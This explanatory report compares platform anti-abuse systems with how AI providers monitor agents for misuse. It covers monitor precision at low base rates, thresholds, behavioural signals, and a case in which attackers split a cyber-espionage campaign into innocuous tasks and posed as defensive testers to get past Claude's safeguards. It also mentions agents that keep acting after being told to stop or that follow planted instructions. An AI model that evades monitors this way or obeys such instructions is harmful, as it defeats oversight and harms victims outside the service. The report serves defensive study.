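# What platform anti-abuse work teaches about monitoring AI agents for misuse

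## How platforms police abuse, and what an AI provider sees instead

Trust and safety refers to the teams and systems an online service uses to find and stop abuse. Social networks, marketplaces and dating apps all employ such teams, which deal with problems ranging from spam and payment fraud to fake accounts and illegal images. Most trust and safety workers are not content moderators, as Shulruff and Menking point out in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (2026), which draws on interviews with 47 people in the field. In the last quarter of 2025 alone, Meta acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook, and it estimated that about 5% of daily active accounts there were fake (Meta, 2026).

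An AI provider sells access to its models through its own apps or through a programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests directly to the model. OpenAI opened its API to outside developers in June 2020. Less than two years later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware, but it also found spam promoting dubious medical products, a kind of abuse already familiar to email providers.

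Many customers now use these models to run agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a web browser or a command line, reads the results and acts on them, with little human input. A session is one continuous run with its own transcript. Misuse is harm that a person directs the agent to do. Misbehaviour is harmful action that the user did not ask for, either because the model is at fault or because someone planted instructions in material the agent read. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. Social networks had little need to distinguish misuse from misbehaviour, since a spam script generally does what the spammer wants.

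### The anti-abuse pipeline

*Facebook Immune System*, a 2011 paper by the Facebook engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla, is one of the fullest public descriptions of a platform's defences. It describes how Facebook checked every read and write action on its site, which came to 25 billion checks a day and 650,000 a second at peak. Many of these checks had to finish while the user was waiting, and the engineers kept the delay for those under 50 milliseconds.

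Suppose someone sends a private message with a link in it. The message is the event, and it arrives with a few basic facts attached. The system looks up or computes many more. Engineers call these measurable facts features. Examples are the worst spam score among the web domains in the text, the number of pages that sender and receiver have both liked, and the number of times anyone has posted the same link in the past hour.

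Next, classifiers, which are programs that learn from past examples, each turn a set of features into a score. One might estimate how likely it is that the sender is a fake account, and another how likely it is that the link is harmful. A policy rule then determines what happens to the message. The rule is a true-or-false expression that an analyst writes, and it can combine several scores. Stein and colleagues give an example with four conditions: the action is a private message, it contains at least one link, the fake-account classifier returns more than 0.41, and the bad-link classifier returns more than 0.74. If all four hold, the message goes to the recipient's spam folder. Otherwise it goes to the inbox.

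Facebook had many responses besides moving the message. The slides for Stein's talk *Protecting the Graph* (2011) list blocks, password resets, text-message checks, short lessons on how to use a feature, and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs.

The last step is feedback, which uses the event as evidence for judging later ones. The fastest counters updated within 10 to 15 milliseconds, so a link that suddenly appeared in thousands of messages could affect the next check. A slower loop, delayed by 5 to 10 seconds, kept richer records on links and internet addresses. The slowest loop took up to a day because it processed all of the previous day's actions to find, for instance, how many different people had posted a link. Recipients' reactions, such as marking a message as spam, fed into the same store of features.

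Platforms put hand-written rules on top of machine learning partly because some decisions have nothing to do with prediction. Behaviour that counts as spam in one region is ordinary contact in another, and the owners of one page may want a stricter filter than the owners of another. Stein and colleagues argue that building such preferences into a trained model would only damage it. Rules can also restrict a model that performs poorly across the whole site to a narrow slice where it does very well. Finally, rules let Facebook run experiments, such as withholding a response from a small group of users to see whether the people who received the suspect friend requests rejected them.

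The engineers could load new rules and models without restarting anything, which mattered because attackers adapted to each defence, sometimes within hours.

This design has lasted. Facebook's *Fighting spam with Haskell* describes Sigma, a later rule engine that also checked every interaction against a set of policies before the interaction took effect. It handled more than one million requests a second. By March 2026 Meta was introducing more advanced AI models to detect violations, but according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

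### Three sources of abuse

Stein and colleagues treat spam as a symptom of three root causes. They needed to know which cause they were facing because the same unwanted friend request might come from a criminal's fake account or from a real but inconsiderate person.

Compromised accounts belong to legitimate users who have lost control of them, usually because an attacker stole the password or put malware on their computer. Facebook locked the attacker out and returned the account to its owner. Attackers valued these accounts for the trust their owners had built up, and used them sparingly.

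Fake accounts were cheaper. Attackers created them by script or by hand to get around limits on individual accounts, make a page look popular, or spam people directly. Facebook deleted them and tried to do so early. An attacker profits from a fake account over its lifetime, so a shorter life lowers what the attacker can sensibly spend on making more.

The engineers called the remaining group "creepers", real users who caused trouble for others, for example by sending friend requests to strangers or passing on chain letters. Chain letters at times reached 1 to 5% of all communication on the site within minutes. Many creepers did not know that anyone minded. Facebook responded by teaching them how to use the product, and the engineers report that this substantially improved behaviour around friend requests.

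Each of these has a counterpart at an AI provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole API keys, the credentials that identify a customer's software, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Fraudulent sign-ups are common enough that Anthropic maintains specific defences against them. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* explains that when genuine customers cause trouble, the company emails them and usually lets them explain or fix the problem before it suspends access, which is similar to Facebook's lessons for creepers.

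Misbehaviour by the model fits none of the three. The account is genuine, its owner controls it, and the owner may have done nothing wrong. The provider therefore has no fake account to delete and no intruder to lock out, and educating the customer may not change what the model does.

### The same machinery, different traffic

AI providers' pipelines for detecting misuse resemble the one Facebook used in 2011. At Microsoft, classifiers score the text that customers send and the text that the model returns. Another stage looks for patterns over time, such as repeated attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. Flagged material then goes to automated review and, in difficult cases, to an employee. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which the classifiers are versions of the company's Claude model. When a classifier detects that a user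 may be trying to produce malware, the system can add instructions to the model's prompt to change how it answers. Social networks such as Facebook could block a spammer's message but had no such control over the tools used to write it.

The traffic entering an AI provider's pipelines differs from a social network's, first in who or what sends it. On a social network, automation was grounds for suspicion, and platforms often responded with a CAPTCHA. On an API, every request comes from a program. In September 2025 Anthropic classed 77% of businesses' API use as automation, in which the customer hands over a task instead of working through it with the model. The figure for its chat app was about 50%. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found a slight rise in collaborative use in both, so the exact shares will have changed. But a provider that treated automation as a warning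 sign would flag most of its business customers.

The victims of AI misuse are usually outside the provider's service, whereas the people who received spam from a Facebook account were also on Facebook. The espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia targeted more than 20 organisations, including government ministries, embassies and makers of drone parts. Another group got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. The passengers took no part in the session in which an agent helped with the break-in, and most would have no way of knowing that an AI model was involved. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence about ordinary misuse, but phishing emails and fake dating profiles also reach people outside the service.

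Facebook's rule was one account per person, but an AI provider's customer may be a company that has built a product on the model and serves thousands of people through a single API key. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it and the end user who sends the queries, any of whom may be the adversary. The provider may not be able to tell end users apart. Microsoft offers its customers a tool that lists potentially abusive users, but the tool depends on user information that the customer chooses to send with each request. Without that information, the provider sees one busy account with a little abuse mixed in, and banning the account cuts off everyone who uses it.

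Facebook could check how many friends an account had and whether a sender and receiver had anything in common. Fake accounts spread spam poorly because they lacked trusted connections. An AI provider's customers don't form a network like this. Two companies that buy access to the same model have no reason to deal with each other through it, so a lack of connections doesn't help the provider identify abuse.

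Despite these losses, the provider can often read the work itself. Facebook saw the lure and could fetch the page behind the link, but the attackers wrote their malware and planned their campaigns on their own machines. When a criminal uses an agent for the same job, the instructions, tool calls and outputs pass through the provider. They can give it much more direct evidence of the crime than a suspicious burst of friend requests. Anthropic could therefore report that the espionage group had agents check whether security products were detecting its malware, and rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it.

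A provider's staff cannot always read this work, though, because some customers pay for privacy. Under zero data retention, OpenAI does not keep an eligible customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing a request, and its staff cannot review them. Automated checks still run on each interaction, but a check that examines one interaction at a time will miss a harmful job spread over many. Anthropic therefore required business customers of its strongest models to accept 30 days of data storage, which many found difficult, especially in regulated industries. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an alternative the company has since announced, in which the data can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, automated systems scan a rolling window of it, and flags go to the customer's own staff. OpenAI is testing a system with a similar aim,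 in which its employees learn only the category and severity of an alert. Under either design, a program can read the work, but the provider's human investigators may never see it.

### What became of Facebook's two advantages

Stein and colleagues believed they had two advantages over their attackers: user feedback and global knowledge. Feedback could be explicit, as when someone reported a user, or implicit, as when someone deleted a post or turned down a friend request. Facebook also had global knowledge because it could see patterns across the whole site and knew what was normal, while each attacker could see only a small part of it.

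An AI provider largely lacks this feedback. In a case of misuse, the user is doing the harm and has no reason to report it, while the victim has no button to press. Customers may still complain about an agent that misbehaves, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page mentions leads from intelligence partners and public sources. These substitutes are likely to be slower and sparser than reports from millions of people clicking "spam".

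The lack of user reports matters most where other signals are weak. Malware on Facebook ran on the victim's own computer, so its IP address didn't reveal the abuse, and the most effective defence the engineers found was to combine a basic message classifier with spam reports from the victim's friends. An agent that follows planted instructions on an honest customer's account is similarly hard to detect because everything about the account looks genuine, but there are no friends to report it.

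Global knowledge carries over better to AI providers, because a provider sees traffic from many customers and can compare one account with the usual pattern. Anthropic looks for unusual spikes in activity this way. Such comparisons are probably harder, at least for human investigators, when each customer controls its own storage.

Before a provider borrows a tool from a social network, it has to establish what the tool relies on and whether that still holds for agent traffic. A CAPTCHA works only where legitimate users are not programs, so on an API it would block paying customers along with criminals. Detecting the same link in thousands of requests requires only a central view of the traffic, which a provider has wherever its customers allow it to inspect their requests.

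## False alarms and missed cases when misuse is rare

A monitor is a classifier or language model that scores an agent's transcript, or a single action, for harm. The provider chooses a threshold and blocks or investigates whatever scores above it. Facebook's spam-folder rule worked this way, with a threshold for each of its two classifiers. At any threshold, the monitor will flag some innocent cases and miss some abusive ones.

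### The precision formula

Recall is the share of abusive cases that a monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Researchers can measure both on test data with any mixture of the two, because each rate concerns only one kind of case. The base rate, also called prevalence, is the share of all cases that are truly abusive, so it is a property of the traffic and not of the monitor. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly abusive. It tells a reviewer how likely the next flag is to be right, and it depends on the other three rates. With base rate b, recall R and false-positive rate F:

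precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are both abusive and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all cases that are innocent but flagged.

Consider a monitor with 66% recall and a 1.5% false-positive rate, close to the figures that *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports for simulated agent traffic. If 5% of accounts are abusive, which is about Meta's estimate for fake accounts on Facebook, then out of 100,000 accounts the monitor flags 3,300 of the 5,000 abusive ones and 1,425 of the 95,000 innocent ones. About 70% of its flags are correct.

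Now suppose the same monitor checks 10 million agent sessions, of which 100 (an invented figure) are malicious. It flags 66 of them, along with about 150,000 innocent sessions. Its precision is about 0.04%, or one correct flag in roughly 2,300.

The monitor performs equally well in both scenarios. It is 44 times as likely to flag abuse as innocent use (66% versus 1.5%), so a flag multiplies the odds of abuse by 44. That makes abuse likely when the odds start at 1 to 19, but when they start at about 1 to 100,000, the flagged session is still almost certainly innocent.

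Better recall would barely help, because a monitor that caught all 100 malicious sessions would still raise 150,000 false alarms. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 7 in a million, more than 2,000 times lower than the rate in the example.

### An old problem in computer security

Security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered software that searches a computer system's logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rarely the thing it tests for occurs.

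Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers produce 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags 1 innocent record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are right. With a more realistic recall of 70%, about 58% are right. The large drop in recall lowers precision only a little, and Axelsson concluded that false alarms are what limit such a system. Axelsson also reviewed published detectors and found that a few came close to the required false-alarm rate, but several had rates between ten and a thousand times too high.

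Axelsson also worried about how false alarms affect the person who receives them. No experiments had tested this in computer security, so Axelsson drew on studies of control rooms, such as those in power stations and paper mills. These studies suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people catch a rare dangerous request. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. For comparison, 1,053 paid testers worked with an agent that asked their permission before it acted, and at some point the researchers swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.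 The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Still, the decline over a session is what Axelsson's argument would predict for people who see one harmless request after another.

Tests of agent monitors often hide the problem because they contain far too many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or anomalous agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the paper's own detectors ranked a random hijacked session above a random innocent one 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be only 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for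 every true one. By the same formula, precision would fall to about 0.4% if one session in a thousand were hijacked.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict an agent's unethical behaviour from a partial record of its run, corrects for the base rate, which it assumes is 8%. That figure is the rate of malicious user queries, used for lack of a better proxy. Even at 8%, no model tested had both few enough misses and high enough precision for reliable use.

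Abbasi and colleagues' experiment also shows that a monitor's false-positive rate depends on the sessions it monitors. When they changed only the proportion of innocent sessions that look like attacks, precision at the 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. A provider with many customers in computer security should therefore expect more false alarms than one whose customers mostly write marketing copy, even if both use the same monitor.

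### Adding a second stage

A common remedy is to pass flagged cases to a second, more careful check, and several AI providers now do this. Suppose the second stage in the example keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. About 59 true flags and 1,500 false ones remain. Precision rises from 0.04% to almost 4%, while overall recall falls from 66% to 59%.

The assumed 1% rate would be hard to achieve because it applies to innocent sessions that the first stage has already flagged, which are the ones that look most like abuse. A company testing the security of its own network, for example, may use the same commands as an attacker. If those commands trigger a false alarm in the first stage, they may well trigger one in the second. A second stage that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sessions might wrongly flag 20% of these. That would leave 30,000 false alarms and a precision of about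 0.2%.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives real figures to compare with the example. The first stage, a quick yes-or-no check, wrongly flagged 8.5% of innocent actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages running, the rates were 0.4% and 17%. The second stage kept about 89% of the true flags, close to the 90% in the example, but it also kept about 5% of the false ones. At that rate, the example would end with about 7,000 false alarms instead of 1,500. Shared errors may partly explain the higher number, because both stages read the same input. The miss rates are uncertain because they come from only 52 real dangerous actions.

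Giving the two stages different evidence can reduce the errors they share. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combined an ordinary classifier, which reads the conversation, with a probe, a classifier that uses very little compute and reads the model's internal activity while it answers. The errors of these two were more independent of each other than those of two ordinary classifiers, and together they let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

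### What AI providers have published

Most of the figures that AI providers published in 2025 and 2026 show how often a safeguard fires, not how often it fires on innocent traffic. When nearly all traffic is innocent, the two rates are close because there are too few true flags to affect the total. The overall rate is then practically a ceiling on the false-positive rate.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and its successor by Cunningham and colleagues describe Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules. The classifiers in the newer paper screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic gave a broader figure when it launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026. IT Brief UK reported on OpenAI's monitor for misbehaviour by its own internal coding agents.

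| Source | What the figure counts | Rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Extra refusals | 0.38% | Conversation |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Flags in December 2025 | 0.05% | Query |
| Anthropic, auto mode | Innocent actions blocked | 0.4% | Action |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 at launch | Safeguards triggered | Under 5% | Session |
| IT Brief UK, on OpenAI | Moderate-severity alerts | About 0.01% or less | Agent run |

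Anthropic's newer jailbreak classifiers reduced false positives modestly. In the newer paper, a rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, compared with 0.05% for the new one. The bigger gains were in cost and in resistance to jailbreaks. The table's 0.38% and 0.05% can't be compared directly, because the first figure counts conversations and the second counts queries.

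When abuse is very rare, even a system that flags only 0.05% of queries can produce mostly false alarms. It would flag 5,000 out of 10 million queries. If 100 of the 10 million were malicious and the system caught every one, 98% of its flags would still be wrong.

OpenAI reports the lowest figure, with about 1,000 conversations triggering a moderate alert out of tens of millions of agent runs over five months. Many of those alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. So a monitor can raise very few alerts on real agent traffic, but it is harder to know whether it also catches most of what it should. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, but that doesn't account for cases both missed.

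Auto mode did much worse in a stress test of 128 scenarios, summarized in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The testers varied how specific the user's instructions were and how much damage an action could do, which are the things that make a user's permission hard to judge. Auto mode blocked 19.8% of innocent actions and let 81% of dangerous ones through, although some of those never reached the classifier because auto mode allows certain actions without checking them. Anthropic's 0.4% came instead from its employees' everyday work. Both figures can be right about the cases they cover, but only everyday traffic indicates how many alarms a provider would face.

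### Requests, sessions, accounts and campaigns

A provider can count abuse by request, session, account or campaign, meaning all the sessions and accounts that serve one actor's goal. The choice of unit changes every rate in the formula. The 100 malicious sessions in the example might belong to 100 separate criminals, or to one group with five accounts. If they belong to one group, the provider has only one campaign to find, and catching one session might expose the rest.

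Recall is usually higher when it is measured over larger units, such as campaigns instead of sessions. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each malicious session, it will catch at least one session in about 65% of campaigns with ten such sessions. Its recall is then 10% per session and about 65% per campaign.

False alarms add up in the same way. If a monitor wrongly flags 1.5% of innocent sessions, and its errors are again independent, an innocent customer who runs 100 sessions has a 78% chance of at least one false flag. A provider that suspended accounts after one flag would soon suspend most of its busiest customers. False alarms also add up within a session. Auto mode's false-positive rate was 0.4% per action, but at the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, but at a 0.4% rate,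 a session with only 26 checked actions would have a 10% chance of at least one false block.

The monitor in the worked example has this problem too. Brown and colleagues counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, but they counted false positives by conversation. The example applies their recall to single sessions, so it overstates how well the monitor catches misuse in a single session.

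Someone has to decide how much data a detector may examine before it counts as having missed an intrusion. Axelsson called this the "unit of analysis problem" and simply set the unit at ten log records. An agent that works for days has no obvious equivalent.

One advantage of larger units is that evidence can build up. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all. If one account in 100,000 is malicious and each flag multiplies the odds of abuse by 44, as in the example, the probability of abuse is about 2% after two flags and about 46% after three. This calculation assumes that the flags are independent, but an innocent security tester may set off the same false alarm every day, and the tenth such flag adds almost no evidence beyond the first. Waiting also gives a real attacker more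 time.

### Where to set the threshold

A provider that knows the probability of abuse still has to decide whether to act. Let p be the probability that a case is abusive, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, since it does harm only if the case is innocent. Leaving the case alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

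p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case and a false alarm are equally harmful, the provider should act when abuse is more likely than not. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, it should act once the probability of abuse reaches about 0.1%. In the worked example, acting on every first-stage flag is justified on average only if a miss is at least 2,300 times as harmful as a false alarm. For flags that remain after the second stage, a ratio of 25 is enough. Flags that barely cross the threshold are less likely to be correct than the average flag, so acting on them requires a higher ratio.

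The p in this rule is a probability, but a monitor's score often isn't one. Suppose a classifier was trained on data in which half the cases were attacks, and on such data a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of an attack. If only one case in 100,000 is an attack in real use, the same score means a chance of about 1 in 11,000. A provider that compared the raw score with the threshold would overestimate the chance of an attack by a factor of about 10,000.

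For ordinary abuse on a social network, the rule means platforms should be cautious about acting, because one more spam account does limited damage, while a wrongly banned user can lose their contacts or their business. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) explains that Facebook needed to prioritise precision because abusive accounts were relatively rare, so a drop in precision would mean acting against large numbers of innocent users.

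Catastrophic harms favor a lower threshold for blocking requests, even when they are very rare. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users but accepted it because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests it blocks for this reason a "safety margin", and it made the margin for cybersecurity larger in Fable 5 than in earlier models.

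A low threshold is easier to defend when false alarms do little harm. A blocked biology question went to a less capable model, so the user usually still got an answer. In auto mode, the agent learns why the classifier blocked its action and tries another approach, and a person steps in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The same false-positive rate would be unacceptable if each flag closed an account.

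The cost rule depends on how much harm a catastrophe would do and the base rate of attempts to cause one, and nobody knows either number. If either estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the decision can reverse. *Constitutional Classifiers* used a simpler method that needs neither number. The researchers set limits on the false-positive rate, such as an increase of at most 0.5% on one set of conversations, and chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. This controls the burden on innocent users, but choosing the limits is still a value judgement.

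Reviewers have limited time, and reviewing weak flags leaves less of it for stronger ones, so teams are pushed to raise their thresholds. At five minutes per flag, the 150,000 first-stage flags in the example would take 12,500 hours to review, and the 1,559 left after the second stage would take about 130. A team with only 40 hours would have to raise the threshold further or leave most of those 1,559 flags unread.

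A provider can therefore use more than one threshold for the same monitor. It might switch a conversation to a weaker model at a low score, ask a person to review it at a higher one, and close the account only after that person agrees. Low thresholds apply only to responses that are automatic, use few resources and are easy to reverse.

Moving a classifier's threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, but a better classifier can reduce both. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. The company said the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research, but it did not publish a miss rate. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from better accuracy and how much from a smaller safety margin.

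## Behavioural signals when every user is a program

Adding a different kind of evidence is one way to get more correct flags from the same monitor. Platforms have long done this with behavioural signals, which are measurable traits of how an account acts, such as when it is active, how much it does and in what order. A spammer can easily reword a message, but sending messages at a human pace means sending fewer.

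### How platforms tell scripts from people

People get distracted and sleep, so the gaps between their messages vary. A simple script that waits ten seconds between messages leaves gaps of almost the same length, day and night. An analyst can measure this regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. The result is close to zero for the script and usually above one for a person who sends a burst of messages and then goes to lunch.

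Volume and repetition are useful signals of spam because each message earns very little, so spammers have to send many, and until recently writing each one from scratch cost too much. Facebook detected this repetition by counting how often anyone had posted the same link in the past hour.

Platforms also record device and network traits, such as the browser, screen size and internet address. A hundred accounts that use identical browsers and connect from one data centre probably don't belong to a hundred people at home. An unusual order of actions is another clue. A new member of a social network tends to look around and add a photo first, so an account that sends fifty friend requests in its first minute stands out.

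None of these traits is harmful in itself. Most of them indicate automation, which is a good sign of abuse only where honest users rarely automate. Like a monitor's flag, a signal multiplies the odds of abuse by the ratio of its rate among abusive accounts to its rate among innocent ones. Suppose half of all spam accounts on a social network are active around the clock, but only one genuine account in a thousand is. Round-the-clock activity then multiplies the odds of abuse by 500. If 60% of malicious accounts and 40% of honest ones on an AI provider's API run around the clock, the same signal multiplies the odds by only 1.5, mainly because it is so much more common among honest accounts. (All four percentages are invented.)

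### Honest customers with the same habits

A software company may have agents review code all night, and a retailer may run one prompt over a million product descriptions. Both send large numbers of nearly identical requests from data centres at all hours, so these patterns don't reliably indicate misuse. Checking for regular gaps between requests doesn't help either, because an agent's timing varies with how long the model takes to answer and how long each tool takes to run, even when nobody is trying to disguise it.

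Like ordinary users, attackers most often use the models for research and troubleshooting, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). In one striking case in the report, APT45, a North Korean hacking group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. But a security company checking which flaws affect its clients could easily send a similar stream of prompts.

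Attackers can use their victims' network traits. CyberInsider, summarising Google's threat report for the third quarter of 2026, describes an intruder who took over an organisation's cloud servers and used AI agents to steal credentials from there. The malicious traffic came from the victim's legitimate addresses. The intruder built and launched the operation in under six hours, and the agents changed internet addresses and fixed errors without waiting for a person. Attackers can fake device traits too. One group in Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces through home internet connections, using browser profiles that disguised its machines.

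*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes what developers should log in applications built on language models. It lists sudden bursts of tool calls under denial-of-service attacks, where the overload is itself the harm. For misuse, it recommends watching for high-risk requests and repeated attempts to get past a refusal. This is a position paper, not an experiment, but the distinction is sensible. High volume can show that a service is under strain, and a provider may cap request rates for that reason alone, but the provider needs other evidence to tell what the customer is trying to do.

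### The study of 832 banned accounts

The most detailed public evidence on which behaviours accompany serious misuse comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The researchers chose these accounts from a larger set of banned accounts because they had enough detail about what each one did.

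The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched the methods in each summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how cyberattackers work. The catalogue groups techniques, such as stealing stored passwords, by tactic, the attacker's aim at each stage. They recorded 13,873 actions covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The median account used 16 techniques. This approach preserves what an account did but loses most of the information about the pace and order of its actions.

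Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: the threat posed by the person or group, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues added the parts because traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their factors, so a zero in any factor makes the whole score zero. Under multiplication, a criminal who had built working malware with the model's help would score zero if nobody had yet found a victim, although a provider would certainly want to know about the case. The drawback of adding is that the score measures how worrying a case is but doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

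Several traits that investigators traditionally rely on were poor guides to this score. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the score, after the researchers removed skill from the score itself. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of 0.27. Squaring these correlations shows that each trait accounts for only 7 or 8% of the variation in risk. Risk profiles did not detectably differ between accounts that used only the chat app, only the API or only agentic coding tools. About 80% of all the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

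Skill probably matters less because the model now supplies much of it. In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled 20.

The strongest marker was lateral movement, or moving from one breached computer to others in the same network. The 54 accounts that used the model for this had a mean risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The highest-risk accounts were also three to five times as likely as the whole group to use other hands-on techniques inside a victim's systems, such as extracting stored passwords or planting web shells (small scripts that let an attacker control a server from outside). By contrast, 84% of accounts sought help evading security defences, and the highest- and lowest-risk accounts did so about equally often.

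A detector that looked only for lateral movement, the strongest marker, would miss at least four in five of the accounts that scored medium risk or higher. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used lateral movement. About 34% of accounts in the first half of the study and 56% in the second scored medium risk or higher, so at least 278 must have reached that level.

The study also contains no innocent accounts, so it can help rank known attackers but can't show how often honest customers would set off the same signal. Companies that test their clients' security, for instance, could set it off because their work involves moving through networks.

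The sample includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, which can distort the correlations. If careless beginners get caught for trivial offences while experts get caught only after a serious break-in, skill will correlate with harm more strongly in the sample than among all attackers. Other patterns of detection could weaken the correlation instead.

Anthropic also designed the score, and Guru and colleagues list lateral movement among the activities with the highest risk weight. The scoring rule may therefore account for part of the gap of almost ten points.

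The marker may also be getting less useful for identifying the most dangerous attackers, since low-skilled attackers may be taking up hands-on work too. Between the two halves of the study, attackers' use of the model to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the overall rise in risk scores.

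### GTG-1002, an attack made of ordinary steps

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

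The attackers built a framework around Claude Code and connected it to standard security tools. A person chose each target, and the framework divided the attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests.

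The agents mapped the systems of several organisations at once, then looked for weaknesses. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests on their behalf, writing an exploit and checking that it would work. A human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in.

Once inside, the agents collected passwords and certificates, tried them on other systems and worked out what each one gave access to. In a second example, Claude spent two to six hours on a database. It copied account details, created a hidden account for later access and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence services. The human spent 5 to 20 minutes approving what to take. The agents kept written records throughout, so the attackers could resume after an interruption, and the group seems to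 have passed its access to other teams afterwards.

Anthropic estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reported that security experts were sceptical of the 80 to 90% estimate. Claude made mistakes that the attackers had to catch, such as inventing credentials or presenting public information as a secret it had discovered.

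At its peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its announcement, but corrected the error the next day. Thousands per second from one customer would stand out on many services, but several per second is probably normal for a business running a few agents at once. Anthropic pointed out that human hackers could not have matched the AI's speed, but on an API that speed only confirms that a program was sending the requests.

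Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, though it doesn't name the specific signal. This fits how the attackers worked, because a check on one small task would have found little wrong, but a long series of such tasks against the same organisations is harder to explain as legitimate use. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

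Guru and colleagues later gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, but its list of techniques was not unusual. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, almost twice the median, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had comparable profiles and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Most of its tools were open-source programs that professional security testers also use.

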